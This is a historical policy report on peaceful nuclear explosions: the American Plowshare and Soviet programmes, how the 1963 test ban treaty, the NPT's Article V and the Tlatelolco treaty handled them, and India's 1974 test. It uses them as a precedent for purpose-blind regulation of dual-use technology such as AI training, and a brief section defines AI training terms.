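# The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions as a precedent for controlling technology whatever its purpose

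## What peaceful nuclear explosions were and what they achieved

Lawmakers who regulate a technology with both civilian and military uses must decide whether their rule should depend on the user's intent, which may be impossible to verify. Governments faced that question over nuclear explosions. American and Soviet engineers spent three decades trying to use them to dig canals, free natural gas and seal burning wells, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose.

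A nuclear explosive device is any device that releases nuclear energy explosively, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. Its yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, by convention 4.184 terajoules. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, according to *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion set off for a declared non-military aim, such as excavation or gas extraction, and "peaceful" refers only to that aim.

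A rule that permits PNEs but forbids weapon tests is purpose-based, because whether an explosion is lawful depends on what the actor wants from it. A purpose-blind rule applies whatever the actor intends. Purpose-based rules work only if an outsider can tell the civilian form of a technology from the military one. This report calls that property distinguishability. It depends on whether an excavation device differs from a warhead, whether the events differ in their seismic signal, crater and fallout, and whether the knowledge gained differs. On knowledge, a team that fires a device to dig a hole also learns whether the design works.

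### The American programme

The US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, set up Project Plowshare in the summer of 1957, naming it after the biblical verse about beating swords into plowshares. Its strongest advocates were physicists at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, especially Edward Teller. Early plans included using nuclear explosions to dig a harbour in Alaska and a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, and to extract oil from tar sands. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the official history, lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973. Some tests set off several devices at once, so there were 35 detonations in total.

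Before the programme's first test, the commission recognised that peaceful devices and weapons had very similar designs. It could not declassify those designs, yet industry would one day have to handle the devices, so it ran the whole programme at the Secret level. Going by the purposes that the department gives for each test, 15 of the 27 were meant to develop explosives or ways of emplacing them, and 12 to try out an effect or an application. *Nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes*, a later Livermore paper, acknowledges that any peaceful use could further weapons research.

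At a Geneva conference in September 1958, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasiliy Emelyanov, called the American explosions a "cover" for continued bomb testing. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) recounts the episode. Milo Nordyke had directed an arms-control centre at Livermore, and his history is the fullest account in English of the Soviet Union's own later programme.

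For most of the 1960s, the United States was mainly interested in excavation. An explosive detonated at moderate depth throws the ground above it into the air and leaves a crater. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter on the history of American testing, the 104-kiloton Sedan test in July 1962, at a depth of 194 metres in the Nevada desert, excavated 12 million tons of earth. The crater was about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Sedan produced more fallout than any other Plowshare test, and the World Nuclear Association reports that the highest concentrations were in Iowa and South Dakota, more than a thousand kilometres away.

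Cratering explosions release some fallout because a crater forms only if the blast breaks the surface, which lets part of the radioactive debris escape. Engineers compare these shots by scaled depth, which is the depth in metres divided by the 3.4th root of the yield in kilotons. Two Soviet shots of 1965 suggest how sensitive the release is to scaled depth. Chagan, 140 kilotons at 178 metres, had a scaled depth of about 42 and released about 20 per cent of its radioactivity into the air. Sary-Uzen, 1.1 kilotons at 48 metres, had a scaled depth of about 47 and released 3.5 per cent. Nordyke notes that water in the rock at Chagan almost certainly added to the release, so depth does not explain the whole difference.

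Another option was a cleaner device. Thermonuclear explosives get most of their energy from fusion, which leaves almost no long-lived debris, but they need a small fission explosion to set them off. The Livermore designers ran nine tests between 1963 and 1970 to reduce the fission share. In a cratering shot, their final device would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-*ton* fission explosion creates.

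This was still not clean enough for a canal. The most ambitious Plowshare project was a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal, which engineers estimated would take about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons. Based on the fallout predictions in *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the builders would have had to keep people out of 16,000 square kilometres during the work and for several months afterwards. A presidential commission on the canal delivered its final report in December 1970, and the excavation work wound down soon after. Project Chariot, the plan for an Alaskan harbour, had ended in 1962. Local Inupiat and conservationists opposed it, and few people saw a use for the harbour.

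The remaining use was extracting natural gas, much of which sits in rock so tight that it barely flows towards a well. A nuclear explosion deep in such rock makes a cavity, and the roof then collapses to form a tall chimney of rubble with fractures reaching out on all sides. Gas seeps into the chimney, and one well can draw it off. *The Plowshare Program*, the Livermore laboratory's own account, reports that the Gasbuggy test of December 1967, 29 kilotons in New Mexico, made a chimney 335 feet (about 100 metres) high, and that gas output rose to between six and eight times the earlier rate. Two tests in Colorado followed, Rulison (40 kilotons) in 1969 and Rio Blanco (three 33-kiloton devices in a single hole) in 1973. Gas companies took part in all three tests.

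The rock held the debris well. In a fact sheet from the Nevada test site, NNSS (2023) reports no radioactive release from the gas stimulation shots before Rio Blanco. But the explosions made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which contaminated the gas and came up with it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union started later and went much further. Its programme, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", began on 15 January 1965 with the Chagan explosion, in a dry riverbed at the edge of the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. The crater was 408 metres across, and its raised lip dammed the river. Spring meltwater filled the crater with 6.4 million cubic metres and the reservoir behind it with another 10 million. Efim Slavskiy, the minister responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, was reportedly the first person to swim in the crater lake. Local cattle still drank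 from both lakes decades later.

Published totals for the Soviet explosions vary a good deal. Official Russian figures, reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, list 124 explosions for economic purposes, which used 135 devices. They separately list 32 tests of "industrial charges", the explosives needed for such work, bringing the total to 156. *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, a compilation from the same official data, divides the 124 by place: 17 at Azgir near the Caspian Sea, seven at Semipalatinsk and 100 elsewhere in the country. Nordyke's total, which also excludes the device trials, is 122.

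Another figure in circulation, 239, matches no combination of the official categories. It equals 124 plus 115, and some accounts give 115 for the main part of the same programme, so whoever first arrived at 239 probably counted most of the explosions twice. The usual comparison with the United States is also misleading, because the American total of 27 includes device-development tests and the Soviet total of 124 does not. With those tests included, the Soviet Union carried out 156 explosions and the United States 27; without them, the totals are 124 and 12.

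The most frequent Soviet use was deep seismic sounding, which the Americans never developed. Geologists set off a charge, typically 500 to 700 metres down, and recorded the waves far away to map the Earth's crust and upper mantle. They did this 39 times between 1971 and 1988. Another 25 explosions made cavities in underground salt to store gas condensate, a valuable liquid. In some fields the condensate contains corrosive hydrogen sulphide, so storing it on the surface requires expensive steel tanks. A 15-kiloton explosion near Orenburg in 1971 made a cavity of 50,000 cubic metres, which held a pressure of 84 atmospheres for 30 days in testing.

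Excavation went no better in the Soviet Union than in America. Soviet planners wanted a canal to carry water from the Pechora, which flows to the Arctic, into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. They proposed to blast the middle 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives, which they expected to cut the cost of the canal by a factor of two or three. For the Taiga test of February 1971, they fired a row of three 15-kiloton devices at the southern end of the route. The trench was 700 metres long and 340 metres wide, but its waterlogged banks slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. By the mid-1980s the government had largely given up on the canal, mostly because of worries about moving so much Arctic water south.

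Sealing runaway gas wells produced the most striking results. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in southern Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough to supply a city the size of St Petersburg. After ordinary methods had failed, engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the runaway well, some 1,500 metres down in a thick bed of clay. They cooled the bottom of the hole so that the heat would not damage the 30-kiloton nuclear device, which they set off on 30 September 1966. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

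Nordyke's revised edition (2000) describes five such attempts to seal wells, of which only a 37.6-kiloton shot in the Russian Arctic in 1981 failed. The engineers there may not have known exactly where the well ran. The World Nuclear Association lists a 1972 closure in Ukraine as unsuccessful, but its own tally includes only one failure in five, and Nordyke reports that the Ukrainian well was sealed. Four of the five attempts therefore probably succeeded.

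The oil and gas results are easier to compare across the two countries, because Nordyke gives them side by side.

| Project | Country | Product | Explosives fired | Output relative to what the field gave, or would have given, without the explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butane | Soviet Union | Oil and gas | 5 | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Grifon | Soviet Union | Oil | 2 | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| Helium | Soviet Union | Oil | 5 | 1.6 to 1.8 times |
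| Neva | Soviet Union | Gas and oil | 6 | more than 20 times |
| Gasbuggy | United States | Gas | 1 | 6 to 8 times |
| Rulison | United States | Gas | 1 | 10 to 15 times |
| Rio Blanco | United States | Gas | 3 | 10 to 15 times |

Neva, in eastern Siberia, stands out for its increase in gas flow. Before the first explosion there in 1976, a nearby exploratory hole produced 3,000 to 5,000 cubic metres of gas a day. Afterwards it produced more than 100,000 a day during tests, along with some oil that nobody had expected to recover. The table omits three Soviet projects with no published results, including a 1969 explosion at a gas field in the Caucasus foothills that Nordyke presumes was a disappointment.

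Outsiders also had trouble telling what Soviet explosions were for. When radioactivity from Chagan reached Japan, the American government took the explosion for a high-yield weapons test that had vented by accident. In 1969 and 1970 Soviet engineers fired three shots, of 31 to 84 kilotons, on the Mangyshlak Plateau east of the Caspian, and described them as experiments in making reservoirs. Nobody is known to have used the craters. Unconfirmed Russian newspaper reports later said that the military had been looking for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke, who had the yields, depths and dates of all three explosions and wrote almost 30 years afterwards, thinks the history of Soviet weapons testing fits that story, but he could not say what the shots had been for.

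### Costs, contamination and the economic verdict

By 1974 the American government and its partners had spent about 82 million dollars on nuclear gas stimulation. The U.S. Department of Energy cites an estimate that 25 years of gas production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. People usually quote this figure against Plowshare, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the 82 million dollars included research and three experimental shots, and a hundredth well would have cost less than the first. The World Nuclear Association even holds that the gas flow was enough for a commercial process, but that tritium made the gas unsaleable.

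According to Nordyke, nuclear gas stimulation could be profitable only if companies used it on hundreds of wells over several decades, which meant hundreds of nuclear explosions under the American West. Designers had by then made a device less than 20 centimetres across that produced under 0.2 grams of tritium, and they projected that commercial use of the gas would expose the public to less than one per cent of natural background radiation. But Americans would not accept a household fuel with any added radioactivity. Meanwhile, drillers were improving hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the same kind of rock with pressurised fluid instead of a nuclear explosive. Congress was unlikely to fund a commercial venture, and the programme closed (at the end of fiscal year 1975 according to the Energy Department, in 1977 according to Livermore).

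*Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a review written after the programme ended, concludes that Plowshare had shown gas stimulation to be technically feasible but left its economics uncertain. It also concludes that the programme had not shown large excavations to be either technically or economically feasible.

The Soviet evidence is more favourable. In Revision 1 of *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, Nordyke judges that deep seismic sounding and oil stimulation appear to have paid for themselves at minimal public risk. Soviet specialists valued the Neva stimulation at 100 million rubles in 1980 prices. Only four of the field's 40 exploratory holes had shown commercial potential, so the explosions seem to have turned a marginal field into a useful one. Geology probably helped, since the Siberian reservoir was limestone and dolomite, while the American ones were mainly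 shale. It also helped that Soviet ministries both ordered the shots and used the results, so the programme, unlike the American one, did not need willing customers or a vote in Congress.

There are reasons to discount these claims. Most of the production and radiation figures come from the ministry that carried out the explosions, and a ruble value from a planned economy is a weak guide to profit. The claim of "minimal public risk" is also hard to reconcile with what happened at some sites. At Grifon, an oilfield near Perm where engineers fired two 7.6-kiloton devices in 1969, caesium-137 and strontium-90 had begun appearing in nearby holes by 1978. Within another ten years the contamination had spread to some 65 production wells, according to a Russian academician cited by Nordyke, and the ministry itself confirmed that regional refineries would not take the oil. In 1971 a 2.5-kiloton seismic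 shot, Globus-1, leaked radioactive gas in a populated part of European Russia. At the first salt cavity built for storage, workers pumping out radioactive solutions spilled enough to contaminate about 3,000 tons of soil.

The American sites have also needed monitoring. The U.S. Department of Energy keeps long-term surveillance plans for places where underground tests left contamination. At Gasbuggy, radioactive material, most likely tritium, has moved through the bedrock.

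Despite these drawbacks, the Soviet programme was still finding uses for nuclear explosions when it stopped. The geologists fired their last sounding shot in 1988. The following year Mikhail Gorbachev halted weapons testing in support of a worldwide test ban and applied the moratorium to peaceful explosions too. The Soviet programme therefore ended because of a policy on weapons, whereas cost and public opposition had ended PNEs in the United States before any treaty banned them. At least a few of the uses the Soviet Union gave up had probably been worthwhile.

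### Terms from AI

The question about purpose has since come up for artificial intelligence, where the activity in dispute is training. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine the model's output for any input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable computers can then run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, a common estimate is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so a model with 10¹² weights that trains on 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models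 of its time, so the amount of compute that distinguishes such a run has risen from year to year.

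## The first treaties and the promise of Article V, 1958 to 1977

Governments first tried to write an exemption for PNEs at the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, which American, British and Soviet delegates began on 31 October 1958. Project Plowshare was a year old and had not yet set off an explosion. In December the delegates adopted a first article, under which each party would prohibit "nuclear weapons test explosions" anywhere under its control. The rule depended on an explosion's purpose, so somebody would have to decide which explosions were weapon tests.

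The Western governments wanted to give that job to an international commission. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based partly on interviews with the participants, describe a planned organisation with 160 to 170 monitoring posts and about 10,000 staff. It would be headed by a commission of seven states, which could authorise peaceful detonations. The Soviet delegation accepted the seven seats but insisted that the three nuclear powers agree on every major issue, while the West wanted majority votes on most questions. Neither rule suited PNEs, because a veto would have let Moscow block any American harbour and Washington any Soviet canal, while a majority could have licensed an explosion that one of the nuclear powers believed to be a weapon test.

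Even with a commission's approval, the owner of a device could learn about weapons by firing it. Negotiators considered letting the other nuclear powers inspect each device before it went into the ground, so that nobody could test a secret design. They also considered preventing tests of new designs by allowing only devices that had been in international custody since before the ban.

Opening the devices would have shown Soviet engineers how American explosives worked. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted Plowshare in public but kept the device designs classified because they closely resembled weapon designs. Custody would have protected the designs, but it would also have fixed them before Livermore had developed the cleaner explosives that excavation needed, leaving a stockpile of little use for digging canals.

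The United States faced the same difficulty in seismic research, for which it wanted to fire nuclear devices to learn how to detect them. The experiments were meant to help police a test ban, but the government still had to decide how much of a bomb it was willing to show. On 1 July 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission discussed a joint programme that would use American and Soviet devices, according to a meeting record hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* reports that later that month Eisenhower wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about opening weapons to inspection for such research.

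The wider talks stalled over inspection of Soviet territory. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that in the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union three. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed an alternative, a partial ban that would need no inspectors because it left out underground tests, the hardest to detect.

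The 1962 draft still had a separate article for PNEs. It allowed a peaceful explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water if the original parties agreed or if it followed rules in an annex. By the summer of 1963, after almost five years, the American government had not settled the terms of its own exemption. The annex was only partly written, and Jacobson and Stein explain that it was still somewhat uncertain how much disclosure the United States would demand from others and accept for itself.

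### The bargain in Moscow

The final negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. The Soviet draft had no exemption for PNEs and no clause allowing a party to withdraw. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, needed a withdrawal clause because the Senate might reject a treaty without one. According to a footnote to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Washington approved his plan on 16 July to give up the exemption in return for the clause. The footnote adds that an amendment might restore peaceful uses later.

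The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the next day whether the United States would drop the article on peaceful uses. The State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* reports that Harriman said he believed it could if Gromyko accepted a withdrawal clause. The drafting committee had meanwhile agreed on most of Article I, but Harriman and Fisher's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* still shows the words "except as provided in Article II" in brackets. Two days after Gromyko's question, Harriman formally made the offer, "though with reluctance", according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

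The Soviet government had its own plans for nuclear excavation. A few days later, Harriman raised peaceful uses again and mentioned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told him of great new projects for canals and for reversing the flow of a river (State Department, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). Khrushchev was giving up, at least on paper, the right to carry out such work.

After the exemption was removed, Article I of the draft still referred only to weapon tests, so a government could have exploded a device in the atmosphere and declared it peaceful. The negotiators therefore added the words "or any other nuclear explosion". Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, later wrote that the phrase was meant to close this loophole. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) quotes his account in full.

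The three governments signed the resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It bans any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also bans explosions in "any other environment", in practice underground, if radioactive debris ends up outside the borders of the state that fired the device. A second paragraph forbids parties to encourage or take part in such explosions elsewhere. Bechhoefer points out that without the clause on debris, a state could have buried a device three feet down and called the test underground.

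Read literally, "any other nuclear explosion" would also have covered the use of nuclear weapons in war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that Kennedy and his advisers discussed the danger that opponents would misread the phrase. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Rusk told Harriman to get it on record with Gromyko that the treaty and self-defence were separate subjects. The State Department's legal adviser then assured the Senate that the treaty did not restrict wartime use. The first rule on nuclear explosions that applied whatever their purpose therefore had an unwritten exception for war.

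In a report to Kennedy, George Ball, the acting secretary of state, gave the official reason for including PNEs in the ban. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a State Department narrative, quotes him as saying it was difficult to tell peaceful explosions from weapon tests "without additional controls". This is true, but the cables suggest it was only part of the reason. The difficulty explains why, after dropping the exemption, the drafters needed a phrase that covered explosions whatever their purpose. It doesn't explain why they dropped the exemption, which they did because Harriman wanted something else more. Ball's wording also left open the possibility that suitable controls could distinguish the two kinds of explosion.

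Soviet motives are harder to establish. Jacobson and Stein report the Soviet argument that Moscow was already allowing the West to explode devices underground and didn't want to extend the right to other environments. Bechhoefer thinks the stated fear of evasion was mostly a pretext and that the Soviets wanted to avoid long legal negotiations over an exemption. He infers this from the size of both sides' underground weapons programmes after 1963, which suggests neither government cared much about limiting weapons development. The inference is reasonable, but he cites no Soviet documents to support it.

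The Western governments expected to get the exemption back. In return for giving it up, they insisted on an easier amendment rule. Amendments would need ratification by a simple majority of the parties instead of two-thirds, though all three original parties would still have to agree. Kennedy also promised the Senate that the United States would keep developing PNEs underground and would seek international agreement to use them in the atmosphere when they became useful. He knew that the Atomic Energy Commission would dislike the result.

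### Craters and borders

The treaty allowed contained PNEs, such as explosions deep in the rock to free gas or make a storage cavity, as long as their debris stayed inside the country. Excavation shots had to break the surface, so their legality depended on how much debris escaped, where the wind took it and how far away the border was. Bechhoefer notes that this was unfair, because the same release might stay inside the country if it came from the middle of Siberia but would cross a frontier if it came from the Isthmus of Panama, where American engineers most wanted to dig.

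The first serious dispute was over Chagan, the Soviet cratering explosion of 15 January 1965. American aircraft and ground stations collected debris from it in the Far East. On 19 January Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), Rusk allowed that the Soviet engineers might have misjudged the yield or the depth. This offered the Soviets an excuse, but the engineers had intended the explosion to throw earth into the air.

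Dobrynin replied six days later that too little debris had escaped to count as a violation. Rusk answered that some debris had clearly left the country. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told senators that the explosion might have been "a technical violation". The Japanese weather bureau reportedly measured more radioactivity from the explosion than from China's first atomic bomb, which had exploded in the open air three months earlier.

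The two governments disagreed on what "radioactive debris" meant. The United States counted gases as well as particles, while the Soviet Union counted only particles. The negotiators had not discussed the definition before signing, although some had foreseen that venting would be a problem.

In April 1965 the Soviet Union complained in turn, when Dobrynin handed over a note about a recent Plowshare experiment. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* volume for those years records that Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took it for a political move. Both countries later conducted underground weapon tests that accidentally leaked radioactive material. An American test called Baneberry sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air in December 1970, and Canada detected particles from it.

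Neither side pressed its complaints very far. In December 1971 an American official told a British diplomat that Washington had counted six Soviet ventings in the past year, and spoke of a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise them. The National Security Archive thinks this was probably a tacit practice. It preserved the treaty but left its central term undefined, so an engineer planning a nuclear canal in 1971 could not have found out how much fallout the treaty allowed.

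### The device and the benefit

The Limited Test Ban Treaty restricted where states could explode nuclear devices, but any state could still build one and fire it underground. That gap mattered more as the technology spread. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee assessed whether the new treaty would stop other countries from getting the bomb. It judged that a country seeking the bomb would need at least one test, that neither geology nor cost would prevent it from testing underground, and that the first test would probably work. A single "peaceful" explosion would therefore have given a government most of what it needed from a test. Bechhoefer goes further, arguing that tests had failed so rarely that a state might acquire weapons without testing at all. If he was right, a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had to cover the device itself.

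The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) covered other nuclear explosives as well as weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts, of August and September 1965, dealt only with weapons. The identical texts that the two governments put forward in August 1967 added "or other nuclear explosive devices" wherever they mentioned weapons, and the final treaty kept the phrase.

Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such devices, or seek help in making them. Neither article has an exception for civilian use, so a non-nuclear-weapon state that builds a nuclear explosive to dig a reservoir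 breaks the treaty just as it would by building a warhead.

Two other articles follow the same principle. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect diversion of nuclear material. These safeguards cover diversion to weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a weapon or other such device before 1 January 1967. A state that exploded its first device later could not join the group, even if it called the device peaceful.

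The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose, but only for non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could keep exploding devices underground for military or peaceful purposes. Article V was meant to compensate the other states by promising them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. In August 1967 that promise was only a paragraph in the draft's preamble. Mexico proposed making it a binding article, and the treaty's two sponsors, the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in January 1968.

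Under Article V, each party undertakes to take "appropriate measures" to ensure that "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" reach non-nuclear-weapon parties without discrimination. These states can obtain the benefits through an international body in which they have adequate representation, or directly from a nuclear-weapon state. Taken together with Article I, this implies a service that would work roughly as follows:

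1. A government with a suitable project, such as a gas field or a harbour, applies to the international body or approaches a nuclear-weapon state.
2. Engineers study whether the explosion would be safe and worth the money, and the governments sign an agreement.
3. The supplier brings the device, lowers it into the hole and fires it. The customer may drill the hole and clear the area, but can never take charge of the device or of the firing controls, because that would be a transfer under Article I.
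4. International observers watch the operation to confirm that the device stays in the supplier's hands. They do not look inside, since the design would help a would-be bomb maker.
5. The customer pays a price that is "as low as possible" and excludes research and development.

This arrangement resolved the problem that the Geneva negotiators had failed to solve, at least for countries without the bomb. Nobody had to determine whether a customer's device was peaceful, because customers would have no devices of their own. The supplier might still learn something from the explosion that was useful for its own weapons, but the NPT was not meant to prevent that.

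The pricing rule was generous. In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission had published provisional charges of 350,000 dollars for a 10-kiloton explosion and 600,000 dollars for a two-megaton one. The larger explosion had 200 times the yield for less than twice the price, so nuclear explosives looked cheapest for very large jobs. Most of those jobs involved moving earth, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty had made it illegal to do this with nuclear explosions wherever the radioactive debris would cross a border.

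### The objection from India and Brazil

India and Brazil thought this was a bad bargain. V. C. Trivedi, the Indian delegate to the disarmament committee in Geneva, said in May 1967 that non-nuclear countries could tolerate a "nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. He thought a non-proliferation treaty should deal with weapons. He considered explosive technology part of nuclear technology, and argued that if it needed international control, the same control should apply to everyone. Brazil argued that a large developing country might want nuclear explosives to dig canals, connect river basins and recover oil and gas. It proposed amendments to protect the right of non-nuclear states to develop nuclear explosives for civil use.

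India and Brazil had practical reasons to object, as well as resentment of the great powers. Article V offered the results of an explosion, such as a hole or a flow of gas, but they wanted the knowledge and industry that produced those results. A customer would depend on a foreign government for the timing, the safety data and the explosive itself, and that government could lose interest. Bechhoefer, who favoured the NPT, concedes that non-weapon states "could rightly proclaim" that the treaty created a monopoly.

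The American government had also encouraged the idea that engineering with nuclear explosives would soon be useful. In 1965, during a dispute with Panama over a new canal treaty, President Johnson had told a commission to study digging an alternative route with nuclear explosives. Bechhoefer calls this "foreign policy by trauma" and blames it for raising hopes of benefits that were years away. Because Washington was promoting the technology for its own canal, it was awkward to tell Brazil that it would lose nothing by doing without it.

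The United States replied that no one could make a nuclear explosive for excavation that could not also be used as a bomb. A device that moves a million tons of rock can destroy a city, and a team that has learned to build such a device knows how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union took the same position. Both governments added that the service would be much cheaper than a national programme, since the customer would not have to pay for decades of research.

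The two sides were partly arguing about different things. India and Brazil could accept that the devices were alike and still ask why the risk of misuse should count against them and not against states that already had thousands of warheads. The sponsors' answer shows that a rule based on purpose would not have worked, but it doesn't show that a rule covering every purpose had to exempt some states. Those states were exempt because they already had weapons and refused to give them up.

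India and Brazil did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This left India free to explode a device underground, but not in the atmosphere, because it had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty. *The Test Ban Treaty*, Delcoigne's 1973 article in the IAEA's bulletin, lists India as a party, so Bechhoefer is mistaken in counting it among the countries that stayed out.

### The Latin American treaty

Brazil had already defended its position in the negotiations for the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and was opened for signature in February 1967. The negotiators wanted to permit PNEs without allowing nuclear weapons, and they wrote two articles that lawyers then disputed for years.

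Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". Article 18 allows parties to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, "including explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons", if they comply with the rest of the treaty, "particularly articles 1 and 5". Article 1 bans nuclear weapons. A party planning an explosion must give advance notice of its date, place, purpose and expected force, the nature and source of the device, and the likely fallout. Observers from the IAEA and the treaty's own agency may watch the preparations and the explosion.

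Brazil declared when it signed that Article 18 let it carry out peaceful explosions by its own means or with others, and Argentina read the article the same way. The wording gives this reading some support. If a device "similar to those used in nuclear weapons" can be lawful, similarity alone cannot make it a weapon under Article 5, and the definition must require something more, such as fitting the device for delivery to a target.

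The United States, Britain and Mexico read the two articles the opposite way. On their reading, Article 18 is subject to Article 5, and every nuclear explosive then known had characteristics suitable for war. A state's right to make its own PNE devices would therefore have no practical effect until someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon. The American declaration on the treaty treats Article 5 as covering all nuclear explosive devices, but accepts that outside powers could still carry out explosions for Latin American states, as under the NPT.

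Each reading makes part of the text nearly redundant. On the Brazilian view, the reference to Articles 1 and 5 restricts almost nothing, while on the American view, the phrase about similar devices matters only when a nuclear power supplies them. The drafters probably chose ambiguous wording because they could not agree on substance. Under their definition, inspectors must judge whether a device's characteristics suit it for war, but the design of a nuclear explosive does not settle that question in the way the definition requires. The dispute lasted until Argentina and Brazil gave up peaceful explosions in the 1990s.

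### Why nobody received an explosion

The NPT came into force in March 1970, and Article V called for negotiations on the promised service to begin "as soon as possible". The IAEA was the natural organisation to run the service, and it convened its first technical panel on PNEs that month. At this and several later panels, American, Soviet and French specialists presented results from their programmes. In 1972 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved guidelines for observing explosions. Observers would mainly check that the device stayed under the supplier's control, without learning its design.

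In 1974 the board adopted procedures for handling requests, and the agency set up a small office for PNE services the following year. The first conference to review the NPT met in May 1975 and endorsed the IAEA as the international body that Article V required. The board then appointed an advisory group to work out the legal questions, including the terms of the special agreements between suppliers and customers. The group reported in 1977. By then the agency had much of the administrative system it needed to supply a nuclear explosion, but it never used that system.

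One obstacle was the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The foreign projects that attracted most attention were excavations: a harbour at Cape Keraudren in Australia, a canal across the Kra Isthmus in Thailand, and a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression in Egypt. Any of them could have sent radioactive debris across a border or out to sea, which the treaty prohibited. Bechhoefer wrote in 1973 that it was time to amend the treaty. He also mentioned an argument that the NPT had already amended it by implication, since the NPT promises benefits that the earlier treaty would partly forbid. No government tested the argument, and nobody obtained the amendment that Western negotiators had hoped for in 1963.

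Contained explosions were legal, but few countries had a reason to buy them. Nuclear gas stimulation had not been profitable even in the United States. The Soviet uses that worked best depended on a ministry that already owned the explosives and on large, thinly populated areas. A small country with one tight gas field could hire a drilling company instead.

Article V also excluded the most likely users of the service, because its benefits were for parties to the NPT. India, Brazil and Argentina had argued hardest for PNEs but had refused to join. They wanted to master the technology, so an offer to fire devices for them would not have satisfied them anyway. India's explosion in May 1974 gave suppliers further reason to be wary of encouraging interest in peaceful devices. The United States was meanwhile closing Plowshare, which left the Soviet Union as the only supplier with a large active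 programme. No government ever signed a contract for an explosion.

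## India's 1974 test and the dispute over its purpose

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosive of its own making under the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both governments to use their help only for peaceful purposes. Whether it kept those promises depended on whether a nuclear explosion could count as a peaceful use, which the contracts did not settle.

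### The reactor and its contracts

The reactor, called CIRUS, was a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, that produced 40 megawatts of heat. Canada provided it under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. Under the agreement of 28 April 1956, which *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises, Canada paid for the design, equipment and supervision from abroad, and India supplied the site and the labour. Abraham and Ramana, two academic critics of India's nuclear programme, quote the main condition, which required India to ensure that "the reactor and any products resulting from its use" served peaceful purposes only. The most important product was plutonium, which forms in a reactor's uranium fuel and can be used in a bomb once a chemical plant has separated it. India opened such a plant at Trombay in 1964.

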